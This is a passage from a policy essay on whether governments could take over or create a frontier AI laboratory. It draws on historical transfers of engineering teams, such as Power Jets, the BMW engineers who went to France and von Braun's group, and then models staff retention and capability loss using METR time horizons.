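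In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to deter nationalisation. Companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and people and governments all over the world could buy their shares. Governments would promise not to expropriate the companies, and having data centres in several countries would make a seizure harder. Influential shareholders everywhere would have a reason to defend the arrangement. Anthropic's flotation is a step in this direction.

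Bostrom also argues that a national project would be less equal than the stock market. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at 0.96 for a project shared equally among Americans alone, who are 4.2% of humanity. The nine founders of the joint laboratory in MacAskill's plan have a little over 9% of the world's population. By the same method, a project shared equally among their citizens would have a coefficient of about 0.91, which is no worse than the stock market. Adding more members would lower the coefficient.

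His practical objections are harder to answer. No international organisation runs a frontier laboratory, and setting one up by treaty could take years, whereas shares are on sale now. But shareholders get only votes and dividends, and a country that bought a tenth of Anthropic would be no closer to training a model itself.

### Whether coercion would ruin what the state took

The blogger jhallard argues that a government that forces its way into a frontier laboratory may end up owning one that is no longer at the frontier. The argument is a thought experiment that continues the Anthropic dispute with invented events.

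In the story, the government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, but the model is out of date within months. It then demands the newest one and finds that the model refuses some military requests. After a legal fight, the company has to retrain the model without the refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, because people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors lose confidence, so the company can't pay for the computing it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and security clearances, which slow the company down further. Customers and staff gradually leave for competitors, which take the lead in developing the most advanced models.

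jhallard's time inside a frontier laboratory gives some weight to the account of how people there might react, but some of the story's premises are stronger than others.

jhallard's premise about money looks weak so far. He expected that merely showing nationalisation was possible would cut valuations across the industry. Since the essay appeared, the government has defended its blacklisting of Anthropic in court, briefly restricted the company's best models and discussed taking stakes in AI companies. Even so, Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year by May, Lichtenberg reports, and the company's value has multiplied since. This is only a partial test, because no one tried to seize the company. In an actual takeover, state funding could also replace the investors' money.

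The premise about staff is better supported. Kim found that a third of acquired workers left within a year of an ordinary sale, and OpenAI staff showed how quickly a whole laboratory can organise when they threatened to walk out in 2023. jhallard adds that many core researchers are already rich enough to ignore a pay rise. But who is most likely to leave may depend on what the state wants. The first people to leave in the story are alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, and they object to a military order. Some of them might welcome a joint laboratory with a safety mission.

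The outcome of a takeover also depends on competitors. If a treaty banned frontier training everywhere else, researchers could still resign or work less hard, but the frontier could not move to another company unless somebody broke the ban. The state would then own the best laboratory in the world, though it might make slower progress than before.

jhallard gives a reply to the argument too, which is that automation may reduce a laboratory's dependence on people who can walk out. A government could then get control by waiting, in what the essay calls "nationalization by patience". AI agents strengthen this reply, since a state that seized the weights and the codebase would get the agents as well, and they can't resign. But waiting is only cheap if the price stays still, and if investors also expect laboratories to need fewer irreplaceable people, they may push the bill higher still.

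## What happened when governments absorbed industrial research teams

The takeover in jhallard's essay is imaginary, but governments have absorbed research teams before. In 1944 Britain bought Power Jets, which had built the country's first jet engine. France hired a group of jet engineers from the German company BMW in 1945. The Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists from their homes on one night in October 1946. In 1960 the US Army transferred its best-known rocket designers, led by Wernher von Braun, to NASA, the new civilian space agency.

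For all four cases, it is useful to ask whether the whole team moved, whether its members chose to move, whether they could continue the same work, how many stayed, and what they produced afterwards.

These four cases can't show how often such transfers succeed, because historians chose cases with a famous inventor or machine, and a team that a ministry absorbed and forgot would have left much less in the archives. But one case is enough to show that a team can move to another country's service and have a new engine running within three years. The records also include the reasons people gave for leaving, which Kim's data on thousands of start-up purchases do not.

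### How Britain bought Power Jets

Frank Whittle had the idea for his jet engine in 1928, as an air force cadet. A jet engine, a kind of gas turbine, burns fuel in compressed air and pushes the aircraft forward with the stream of hot gas. In 1936 he set up Power Jets with two former air force pilots, Rolf Williams and James Tinling, and a firm of investment bankers. According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline sympathetic to Whittle, his first engine ran in April 1937, and a later one powered an aircraft for 17 minutes in May 1941.

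Private investors paid for very little of this. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, reports that the government met all the company's expenses from July 1939. By the end of 1943 it had spent about £1.3 million, more than sixty times what the investors had put in. That included a new state-owned factory at Whetstone, Leicestershire.

The Ministry of Aircraft Production wanted established companies to make the engines in quantity. It started with the car maker Rover, whose engineers redesigned Whittle's engine with the ministry's support but without telling him. Rover and Whittle's company, Power Jets, quarrelled so badly that in December 1942 the ministry proposed that Rolls-Royce take over Power Jets. The ministry could not legally force one private company to sell itself to another, and the two companies couldn't agree on what Power Jets was worth. Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet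 factory instead, and made Whittle's engine reliable.

In April 1943 Whittle himself proposed nationalising the whole jet industry. He argued that only Power Jets' shareholders had risked private money, so nobody else deserved to profit from the invention. The minister, Sir Stafford Cripps, decided to nationalise only Power Jets. According to Hansard (1944), the record of debates in Parliament, he wanted a permanent state-owned research centre for gas turbines, and the country had no builders or materials to spare for a new one in wartime.

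Cripps told the directors that if they didn't agree a price quickly, he would take back the factory, direct all the staff to a new government company and leave Power Jets with its patents and other paper assets. The ministry refused to let an arbitrator set the price. In January 1944 the directors accepted about £135,500, roughly a tenth of what the state had already spent on the company. Williams and Tinling received nearly £47,000 each, and the outside investors got back a little over three times their stake. Whittle had already given his shares to the state. A royal commission awarded him £100,000 in 1948.

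This was formally a purchase by agreement, but the directors had little choice and the staff had less. Cripps could make his threat because the state owned the buildings and had emergency powers over labour. A government dealing with a modern AI company would not have those powers, and would own the facilities only if it had paid for the data centres.

### The first two years under the state

At first the team continued its work. According to Hansard, Cripps instructed the new state-owned company to design and build prototype engines, and to make small batches so that it could take a design as far as the production stage. Hansard also records that the company was to report its results to everyone working on gas turbines, and that Cripps promised private engine makers could use those results.

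The ministry also moved the gas turbine group of the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aircraft research centre at Farnborough, into Power Jets. The group's leaders resented the merger as much as Whittle's people resented nationalisation. William Hawthorne, one of the group's leaders, called the merger "a great tragedy" for the RAE.

Even so, the company seemed to be doing well. Its staff grew from 1,086 to 1,327 in the first year, and it had its own aircraft for testing engines in flight. According to the Science Museum Group's *Power jets (Whittle) W2/700 Turbojet engine, with starter motor*, the team considered the W2/700, from the last series the company made, its best engine. Whittle spent about the first four months in hospital, so the company could evidently run without him for a while.

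The growth is weak evidence that staff were content. Britain's wartime labour controls probably stopped many of them from leaving, and engineers were unlikely to quit a jet fighter programme during a war anyway. A joint laboratory that took over a company in an emergency might also see few departures, and learn how its staff felt only when the emergency ended.

### The resignations of 1946

By the end of the war Cripps had left the ministry, and the large engine makers no longer needed Power Jets. Whittle wanted the company to develop each engine to production standard, make a trial batch and then pass the design to a manufacturer. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland, which both had their own successful jet engines, strongly opposed this and threatened to stop cooperating with Power Jets if the government allowed it.

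Whittle resigned on 22 January 1946. He told the press that he had no dispute with Power Jets but disagreed with the policy "imposed on" it, according to a report from London in New Zealand's Evening Star (*Jet Propulsion*, 1946). In February the ministry announced that a government department would run the research from then on, and said this was a matter of policy and no reflection on the company's work (Papers Past's *Research in Future*). Power Jets formally became the National Gas Turbine Establishment on 1 July 1946.

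Sixteen specialist engineers had resigned by mid-April. One told a London newspaper that the government had ordered them to stop making jet turbines for flight and do only experimental research. "We had some very promising designs on the way," he said (*Jet Engine Experts Resign*, Chronicle (Levin), 1946). *Jet Experts Want to See Their Engines Made* (Papers Past) reports that team members also complained about official forms and circulars, and that the chief mechanical designer accused the aircraft industry of having "rigged" the whole thing.

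On 15 April the Minister of Supply, John Wilmot, answered a question in the House of Commons about the resignations. He said the government could help most by concentrating on research and leaving manufacture to industry, whose large factories would be valuable in another war (Hansard, 1946). Aircraft were already developed this way, he said, with the RAE supplying scientific data and companies designing and building the planes. The government had waited until peacetime to make the change because it couldn't risk the disruption during the war. He regretted that some staff felt unable to accept the new work, but was confident of finding enough others.

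Frederick Erroll, the Conservative MP who had asked the question, suggested that the engineers had refused to be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants". Another member asked what salaries the government had offered them, and Wilmot couldn't answer without notice. So pay may have mattered too, but the reports contain nothing about it.

Four more engineers and four draughtsmen resigned at about the same time. The Evening Star's *More Resignations* (1946) reports that they left after an official announcement that this was a suitable time to go for men who did not wish to become civil servants. The announcement seems strange if the government hoped to keep the team. Either it didn't mind losing them, or nobody had thought about how the announcement would sound.

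The sympathetic timeline puts the sixteen resignations in January, together with Whittle's, but Hansard and the newspapers put them in April and are more likely to be right, because they reported the events at the time. An official at Power Jets claimed that the company had always been meant to do research and leave manufacture to others. That was true of large-scale production, but the instructions of 1944 allowed prototypes and small batches, so the engineers were right that they had lost something.

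### How much Britain lost

The sixteen engineers, the second group of eight and Whittle made up less than 2% of the staff that Power Jets had a year earlier. The retention rate, the share of transferred staff still there, would therefore have looked good, even though the people who left were the ones who designed complete engines. Shepherd wrote that April, in *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, that most of Whittle's fellow engineers had resigned and the research officials had remained.

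There is no published count of how many stayed longer. Some key people had already begun to leave in October 1945, so the total loss was larger than the resignations reported in newspapers. At least one researcher, Henry Cohen, stayed only briefly. He had moved from the RAE to Power Jets in 1944, ran the new establishment's heat transfer section until 1947 and later became a lecturer at Cambridge (Cambridge University Engineering Department, 1996).

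Those who stayed were probably better suited to the new job. The RAE scientists had been doing government research before the merger, and their head, Hayne Constant, later directed the new establishment. The order to stop making engines took away the engine designers' main job but changed little for scientists who studied airflow over turbine blades. Kim's finding that acquired staff leave when they don't fit their buyer would lead us to expect much the same split.

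The establishment lasted until 1982, when the RAE absorbed it. The National Archives' *Records of the National Gas Turbine Establishment and predecessors* describes its work as basic research, experimental design of components, and reports for industry and the armed forces. In 1955 it completed a move to a larger test site at Pyestock, near Farnborough. It did what Wilmot wanted, but it could no longer design and build a complete engine.

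Shepherd thought the break-up was a personal tragedy for the team but no threat to British progress, since other companies were already carrying the work forward "at amazing speed". The record mostly supports him. Since 1941 all the firms working on jet engines had been exchanging results through a committee, and had agreed to leave arguments about patents until later. Rolls-Royce used the aerodynamic design of the W2/700 in its Derwent V, which set a world speed record of 606 miles per hour in 1945, according to *Power Jets* in Grace's Guide. Rolls-Royce's larger Nene engine had run in October 1944, six months after the project began, and was then the most powerful jet engine in the world. Giffard, in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, concludes that Britain ended the war with an unrivalled range of designs.

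A report at the time said that only two of the sixteen who left Power Jets would stay in the aircraft industry, and that the others had taken jobs developing turbines for surface transport. The best-documented of Power Jets' leavers is Bob Feilden, who had managed the tests of Whittle's flight engine. Bray and Moulton (2005) recount in *Geoffrey Bertram Robert Feilden CBE* that he joined Ruston and Hornsby, a maker of diesel engines in Lincoln, in 1946 and gathered a small team there, including several former colleagues from Power Jets. Their first industrial turbine ran in 1949 and went into production in 1952. The company was still making it 37 years later, when the turbine and its successors were running in 75 countries.

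Nahum goes further than Shepherd, arguing that the ministry was too patient with Whittle and should have moved the work to established companies sooner. He contrasts this with Germany, where the air ministry gave most of its support to BMW and Junkers and sidelined the inventor, Hans von Ohain. Some of Whittle's colleagues also thought he had limits, and Feilden told Nahum that putting Power Jets at the centre of the post-war industry was "a total illusion". But Lord Kings Norton, who as Harold Roxbee Cox had chaired Power Jets under state ownership, thought that Whittle was brilliant enough to have done anything and that the government had treated the company very badly.

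The loss from engines that the team never finished is harder to judge. One of them, the LR.1, was an early turbofan, the type most airliners now use, and Britain might have had turbofans in service sooner if the work had continued. But Rolls-Royce and de Havilland had more money and far more experience of making reliable engines, and designers tend to be optimistic about their unfinished designs.

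The government establishment therefore lost much more than the country did. The loss was tolerable for Britain because several of its companies had the know-how and hired the people who left. Similarly, if a joint AI laboratory absorbed one company while rivals continued, people who left could join those rivals, and the field would carry on without the laboratory. But if training elsewhere were banned, any expertise the laboratory lost would be lost to everyone.

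### The BMW engineers who went to France

Hermann Oestrich led the team behind the BMW 003, one of the few jet engines that Germany put into production. The team surrendered to American forces on 5 April 1945 and handed over its technical data, according to AARG's *SNECMA Atar*. The Allies took Oestrich to England for part of that summer. The Americans then offered jobs in the United States to him and a team of his choice, but wouldn't let them bring their families.

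Oestrich accepted a French offer instead. All-Aero's *SNECMA Turbomeca Atar / M26 / Super Atar* (2025) says that the French smuggled him out of the American occupation zone. By September he was working in a former Dornier aircraft factory at Rickenbach, near Lake Constance, in the French occupation zone. Other BMW engineers and people from several other German firms followed him, bringing the group to about 200. The team therefore combined part of his old BMW department with newcomers.

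The group's new engine extended work the engineers had already spent years on, though accounts differ on whether it grew out of the BMW 003 or a larger BMW design, the 018. They called it the Atar, after the French initials of their workshop, and first ran it on 26 March 1948, about two and a half years after they had settled in Rickenbach. In 1950 around 120 former BMW engineers joined Snecma, the French state's engine company, according to All-Aero. That is 60% of the original 200, but the 200 included people from other firms, so 60% is not a reliable retention rate.

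Later versions of the Atar powered several generations of French military aircraft, including the Mirage III fighter and the Super Étendard, which the French navy flew until 2016. In 1945 France was well behind Britain and the United States in jet engines, so this is probably the clearest success of the four.

The Allies already had BMW's data, but France was the one that hired the people and built a line of engines from the work. This fits what happened with the German documents that the Allies copied after the war. But the United States had much less need of BMW's design, because in 1941 it had received a complete Whittle engine and drawings, along with two Power Jets engineers to explain them. Nobody knows whether France could have built its engines from the documents alone.

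We also don't know how much the ban on families influenced Oestrich, since the French made a good technical offer as well. The case is still relevant to a joint laboratory, which will need security rules at its site. Allowing families would have been a very small expense for the Americans compared with the value of the team.

Oestrich's engineers had few other options. Germany was occupied, its aircraft industry had shut down, and they could go on designing jet engines only by working for one of the victors.

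### The German specialists taken to the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, by contrast, removed about 2,300 German specialists and their families from its occupation zone on the night of 21–22 October 1946. Soviet officials came without warning, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*. A government decree in April had ordered the transfer of more than 1,000 aircraft specialists to plants near Moscow and at Kuybyshev, on the Volga, so the Soviet side had had six months to prepare (Aviation of World War II). Of the 2,200 people on the list for the operation, 1,250 were aircraft specialists (RussianSpaceWeb, *German A-4 team in Moscow*).

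Only a few of the German engineers had wanted to leave Germany, but their new employers kept many of them in their old groups and expected them to continue developing the engines they had worked on there. Engineers from Junkers, the aircraft and engine maker, worked at a plant in Kuybyshev. Ferdinand Brandner, one of their leaders, had gone from a prisoner-of-war camp to another Soviet engine factory before coming to Kuybyshev.

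The CIA report *Soviet-German Research and Development Activities at Zavod No 2* lists what the Junkers group at the Kuybyshev plant had achieved by the end of 1951. A BMW 003 engine passed its official acceptance test in the autumn of 1947. The report's informants believed that the Jumo 004, a wartime Junkers engine, went to a factory in Kazan for series production. The group also worked on two newer and more powerful engines, the 012 and the 022, the second of which was an ancestor of the NK-12 that still powers Russia's Tu-95 bombers.

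Work on one of the plant's test stands was behind schedule in December 1951, partly because materials were short and partly because the Soviet authorities had begun sending qualified German supervisors home. In early 1952 trains brought specialists from the aircraft companies Junkers and Siebel back to East Germany. The first two trains carried 425 passengers, including families, according to an informant whose account the CIA circulated without checking.

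So skilled people can do useful work under duress, at least for about five years. We can't tell whether they did their best, because the records can't show what ideas they kept to themselves.

The Soviet Union's best-known early jet engine came mainly from Britain, not from the Germans. In 1946 Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union Rolls-Royce engines. Nahum counts 25 Nenes, while FlightGlobal reported 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents between 1946 and 1948. Soviet engineers under Vladimir Klimov copied the Nene for the MiG-15 fighter, and factories built over 39,000 engines of that type. A British minister later said that the sales had cut Britain's lead of perhaps five years by about two.

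Klimov's team copied the Nene from complete engines, without the people who had designed it. The Nene was already a finished, reliable product, and Klimov's engineers had experience making the German Jumo 004. Licences also tend to work when the technique is fairly mature and the recipients are skilled. Copying gave the Soviet Union a fighter engine in quantity, while the German engineers were more useful for developing new engines.

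### Von Braun's group moves to NASA

Von Braun's group moved from one part of the US government to another, so it was not strictly an industrial team by then. Its core had designed the V-2 missile for Germany and worked for the US Army since 1945. By the late 1950s it was a large organisation in Huntsville, Alabama, that could build almost anything it designed. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched its first satellites, the group proposed a rocket much larger than any the United States had, which became the Saturn (*The First Steps*).

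The Army had no military use for a rocket that size. Herbert York, the Defense Department's research chief, thought the American space programme was a "mess" and wanted to move the group and its rocket to NASA, according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch sites. NASA had already asked for about half the group in October 1958, but the Army refused to split it. The group stayed with the Army for another year and worked on NASA's orders. In October 1959, President Eisenhower decided to transfer the whole group.

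NASA took over technical direction of the Saturn that November, eight months before the staff formally changed employer. According to NASA, 4,670 Army civil servants became its employees on 1 July 1960, and the transfer also included buildings, equipment, projects and 1,840 acres of land. A table of NASA staff figures on The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, puts the number of people transferred at 5,367, perhaps because it counts some staff outside Huntsville.

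Members of von Braun's team could choose between NASA and staying with the Army's missile agency, according to NASA Earth Observatory. The choice was easy because at NASA they would keep the same town, laboratories, boss and rocket project, and could aim for the Moon, which the Army couldn't let them do. An Army historian said fifty years later that "everything kept moving forward" (U.S. Army's *Army builds early foundations of NASA space program*). An official historian might be expected to say so, but the first Saturn did fly in October 1961, less than 16 months after the transfer, and a later version carried astronauts to the Moon in 1969.

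The group's centre also had a third of all NASA's employees at the end of 1960, so NASA could hardly absorb the group the way a big company absorbs a start-up. Kapoor and Lim's results for chip makers are consistent with this.

*The Center in the Saturn Years*, a chapter from a history of the Huntsville centre, describes laboratories whose staff wanted control over every phase of a project, from design to launch, and could manufacture anything from small test models to complete missiles. NASA let them keep this role at first, but over the 1960s companies such as Boeing built most of the Saturn V, and the Huntsville engineers spent more of their time supervising these contractors.

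### Comparing the answers

Power Jets needs two rows in the table, because the state changed the team's work two years after it bought the company.

| Case | Moved whole? | By choice? | Same work? | Who stayed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Jets, 1944 | Yes, and gained the RAE's turbine group | No | Yes | Staff grew from 1,086 to 1,327 in a year | The W2/700 engine |
| Power Jets, 1946 | No | Staff could accept the change or resign | No, research only | Most researchers, few engine designers; total unknown | Component research for industry until 1982 |
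| Oestrich's group, 1945 | Partly, with people from other firms | Yes, but with few alternatives | Yes | About 120 joined Snecma in 1950 | The Atar, first run in 1948 |
| Germans in the Soviet Union, 1946 | Often in their old groups, with families | No | Mostly | Not free to leave; many went home in the early 1950s | Improved German engines and an ancestor of the NK-12 |
| Von Braun's group, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4,700 moved | Saturn rockets |

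The table fits the idea that a team survives if it keeps its work, but less strongly than it seems to. The Germans working in the Soviet Union couldn't leave, and Power Jets' staff probably couldn't leave easily before the war ended, so neither the Soviet case nor Power Jets' wartime period tests whether interesting work keeps people. Among the teams that were free to go, Oestrich's and von Braun's kept their work and largely held together, while Power Jets lost its work and broke up. These are only three cases, and the teams differed in many other ways.

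Power Jets itself is a better comparison, because the company, the site and many of the people were the same in 1945 and 1946. The engineers said they resigned because the government had stopped them making engines. But the war had also ended, private companies were hiring, and some people had started to leave before the government announced the change. The ban probably explains why so many engine designers left in the same month, but it doesn't explain every departure.

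Whether staff move by choice seems to matter less for their immediate output than for what happens later. The Soviet Union got working engines out of Germans it had abducted, but eventually sent them home. Oestrich's engineers went on to join the French company that made the Atar.

All four teams also worked on machines that visibly ran or flew, and governments were almost the only customers. A private company could rarely offer a rocket designer much more than NASA could. AI staff have much better offers from private companies, so even a well-run transfer would probably lose more of them than von Braun's group lost. Oestrich's team needed two and a half years to produce a first result, which would be too slow in AI.

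These cases are most relevant to deciding what a joint laboratory is for. Some governments may want it to study safety and leave training the largest models to companies, much as Wilmot left engines to Rolls-Royce. That might be a sensible division of labour, but it would be a poor reason to acquire a company's training team, because engineers who like building models would probably leave. A safety laboratory would do better to recruit people who already do safety research, just as the RAE scientists already did government research. If the laboratory is meant to train frontier models, governments should commit to that in its founding treaty, and staff should read the commitment before deciding whether to join.

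The members would also need to agree on what happens to the people who leave. Most of Power Jets' engineers took jobs in other British companies, so Britain kept the know-how it had paid for. Engineers who left a joint laboratory might nearly all go to firms in one member state, most likely the United States, in which case the other members would have paid to train engineers for that country's industry.

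## Estimating how much capability a transfer would lose

A government choosing between an operator contract, a purchase and a new laboratory would need to know how many months of delay each would cause. The historical transfers are too few and too varied to show this. Research on bankrupt companies, on analysts who change employers and on factories that cut production gives better measurements, though none of it concerns AI. A rough estimate can be made by working out how many key groups would lose people, how long those groups would take to recover, and how far AI would advance in the meantime.

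### When teams break up

*Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) followed American inventors whose employers, about 950 companies, went bankrupt between 1980 and 2015. It compared inventors whose company had already filed for bankruptcy with inventors whose company would file later.

After a bankruptcy, inventors filed about 4% fewer patents on average. The gap grew to 6% by the third year and then stopped growing. In the year of the bankruptcy filing and the year after, an inventor's chance of still having more than three-quarters of her earlier co-inventors as colleagues fell by a third. Two years later, inventors' new teams were as stable as their old ones had been.

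Inventors who had depended on their teams took longer to recover, while those who had always worked alone lost very little. Inventors who had shared every patent with colleagues filed 6% fewer patents than those who had shared none, and other inventors cited their patents 10% less often. Most of this gap had closed after five years. Two years after the bankruptcy, they were also 12 percentage points less likely to be filing patents at all.

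The losses can be worse when colleagues are separated permanently. Baghai and colleagues cite a study by Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, who found that inventors were still 15% less productive eight years after a co-inventor died. After a bankruptcy, many colleagues end up working together again.

The losses of 4% to 15% are averages per person, so they may understate what a whole laboratory would lose. Many inventors can carry on with their own projects when a colleague leaves, but a frontier model comes out of a single long process. If the only two people who understand one part of it resign, hundreds of others may have to wait. Baghai and colleagues also can't rule out that bankruptcy hurt team inventors for some reason other than the break-up of their teams.

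The best-known research on moving star performers, led by Boris Groysberg, concerns stock analysts on Wall Street. *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) found that stars usually did not do as well after moving to another bank. Their performance fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years. The data run from 1988 to 1996, according to an earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda. A 2004 *Harvard Business Review* article by Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria, covering 1,052 star analysts at 78 banks, put the average fall in performance at about 20%.

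Results varied widely around this average. Analysts who moved to a weaker bank or moved alone did worst. Those who moved between equally good banks recovered after two years. Those who moved to a better bank or brought teammates with them had no significant decline.

This is encouraging for team transfers, but a magazine's poll of investors identified the stars, so part of the decline may reflect lost contacts. A bank that hires a whole team has also probably chosen an unusually good one. A new joint laboratory would resemble the weaker bank, at least until its codebase and clusters worked well. People who joined it one at a time would therefore be in the worst position.

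### When the work stops

Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, studied whether other companies keep using a firm's inventions after it closes. They counted how often other firms cited the 5,179 patents of 57 hard disk drive makers, 40 of which left the industry between 1977 and 1997. They excluded acquired companies. After a company closed, other firms cited its patents significantly less, although the effect faded over time.

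The patents were still public, but competitors could no longer watch the company and see which ideas it pursued or dropped. Hoetker and Agarwal considered other explanations, such as firms no longer citing a patent when nobody was left to sue them. But that should have reduced citations to all patents about equally, and the drop was larger for older companies, larger teams and patents that built on the company's own earlier work. In those cases, more of the know-how was probably not written down in the patent.

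Companies that stay open also lose knowledge. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) showed this using Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built. Aircraft makers expect each plane to take fewer hours than the one before. The TriStar followed this pattern until orders fell in the mid-1970s, when Lockheed built fewer planes and the hours per plane started to rise. Benkard estimated that the company lost roughly 39% of its stock of experience each year, or about 4% a month, and had to replace it by building more planes. Only part of the experience from building one version of the TriStar carried over to a new version.

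An old rule of thumb in the aircraft industry is that labour per plane falls by a fifth each time total output doubles, so losing 39% of experience would raise the labour for the next plane by only about 17%. Nobody has measured whether AI teams forget faster or slower than Lockheed's assembly workers did. If they forget at the same speed, they would lose nearly a third of their experience during a nine-month break from large training runs, even if nobody resigned.

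The US government lost the process for making a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank. It had stopped production in 1989 and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the warheads. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the agency in charge had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The resulting problems delayed the first refurbished warheads by about a year and cost about $69 million.

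Better records would have been of limited help. Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, reported the same year that engineers had rebuilt the old process as they understood it and still got poor results. The original product had depended on a detail that its makers never knew was important. Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge. Interviewing the retired staff wouldn't have uncovered it, and the engineers found it only by comparing the old process with the new one. A joint laboratory could have the same problem with a training recipe, but it could compare the old and new processes much more easily if the old laboratory were still running.

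### How many groups survive

None of these studies measures how many working groups a transfer would break, but a simple model can estimate it. Suppose a group needs *k* particular people to do its job, and each of them stays for the first year with probability *r*. If they decide independently, the group survives the year intact with probability *r*^*k*.

Kim's study of start-up acquisitions suggests two values for *r*. A third of acquired workers left in the first year, which gives 0.67, compared with 12% of ordinary hires, which gives 0.88. The table applies both values to a laboratory with 30 key groups, a number chosen for illustration.

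| People the group needs | Intact at *r* = 0.67 | Of 30 groups | Intact at *r* = 0.88 | Of 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.88 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 13 | 0.77 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.68 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 4 | 0.53 | 16 |

Managers can read the first row directly from the retention rate. The loss is much greater if groups need two or three people, and it grows faster with group size at the lower retention rate. A laboratory that kept two-thirds of its staff could lose more than two-thirds of its groups of three.

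The quickest way to improve these figures is to train a spare person in each group. If a group has three people and any two can do the job, its chance of surviving the transfer rises from 0.45 to 0.75 at the lower rate, and from 0.77 to 0.96 at the higher one. Out of 30 groups, about 22 would then survive at the lower rate and about 29 at the higher one.

Kim's rates cover all staff, and *r* may be lower for the people a joint laboratory most needs. AI agents could reduce the loss, because a group of three would need only two people if an agent with good logs could replace the third. The rebuild test would give better values for *k* than any guess.

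### People who leave together

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to stay or leave. In practice, people follow a leader they trust, share a grievance (as the engine designers at Power Jets did), or accept a rival's offer to hire the whole group. If people stay or leave together, more groups survive intact than the formula predicts.

If two people each have a probability *r* of staying, the chance that both stay is *r*² + *ρr*(1 − *r*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions. The correlation is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if the two people always make the same decision. At *r* = 0.67, the chance that both stay is about 0.45 when *ρ* = 0 and 0.67 when *ρ* = 1.

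| How the two people decide | Both stay | One leaves | Both leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (*ρ* = 0) | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Partly together (*ρ* = 0.5) | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Always together (*ρ* = 1) | 67% | 0% | 33% |

In every row, a third of the people leave. When they leave in pairs, more groups lose nobody, but more groups also have no one left who can teach a replacement.

Departures could also spread across more groups if managers respond to one resignation by paying the group's other member a great deal to stay. At *r* = 0.67, the share of intact groups could then fall as low as 34%, but every group would keep at least one person.

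Whole laboratories can also move together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff like the new arrangement and 88% stay, or that they dislike it and only 46% stay. The average is still 67%. But of 30 groups of two, either about 23 or about 6 would survive, and neither number is close to the average of 15.

### From lost people to lost months

The delay caused by broken groups depends on how long each group takes to recover. This example assumes that a group with one experienced member left needs two months to train a replacement, and that a group with nobody left needs six. It also assumes that the groups recover in parallel, but that the laboratory can't train its next big model until the last group is ready. These assumptions are guesses, chosen to show how the calculation works.

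The work then moves only as fast as the slowest group, so a single empty group delays it by six months. With 30 groups of two people who decide independently, the chance of at least one empty group is 97% at the lower retention rate and still 35% at the rate for ordinary hires.

| Expected months lost | *r* = 0.67 | *r* = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, deciding independently | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Two people who always stay or leave together | 6.0 | 5.9 |
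| Three people, any two enough, deciding independently | 4.7 | 1.6 |

When people leave in pairs, more groups stay intact, but the expected delay is longer. At the higher retention rate, it rises from 3.4 months to 5.9, because the chance that at least one group is left empty rises to 98%. A spare person shortens the delay most when few people are leaving.

The groups' recovery times and the rule that everyone waits for the slowest are probably too simple. A laboratory could borrow an expert, train a smaller model in the meantime, or launch without one group and accept a worse result. A fault like SmolLM3's might also appear only after launch, which would add the wasted run to the delay. The time that testers spent stuck during a rebuild test would be a much better basis for the estimate than the two and six months above.

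The laboratory also loses time while it moves. If nobody launches a large run for three months because staff are changing sites and security arrangements, a transfer with independent decisions would set the laboratory back about nine months at the lower rate and six and a half months at the higher rate.

### What a lost month is worth

Nine months was a tolerable delay for most of the machines in the earlier cases. Whether it is tolerable for AI depends on how fast models are improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures this with time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve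 predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure with other METR staff, reported in March 2025 that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is five doublings, or one every four months, which is close to the published figure even though the tasks changed.

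A delay of *m* months therefore loses *m*/3.6 doublings, which divides the horizon the laboratory would have reached by 2^(*m*/3.6). A nine-month delay loses 2.5 doublings, a factor of about 5.7. If a laboratory whose best model would have had a 27-hour horizon today had stood still for nine months, that horizon would be just under five hours.

| Months lost | Doublings at 3.6 months | Factor | Factor at the older pace of 7 months |
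|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 3.3 |

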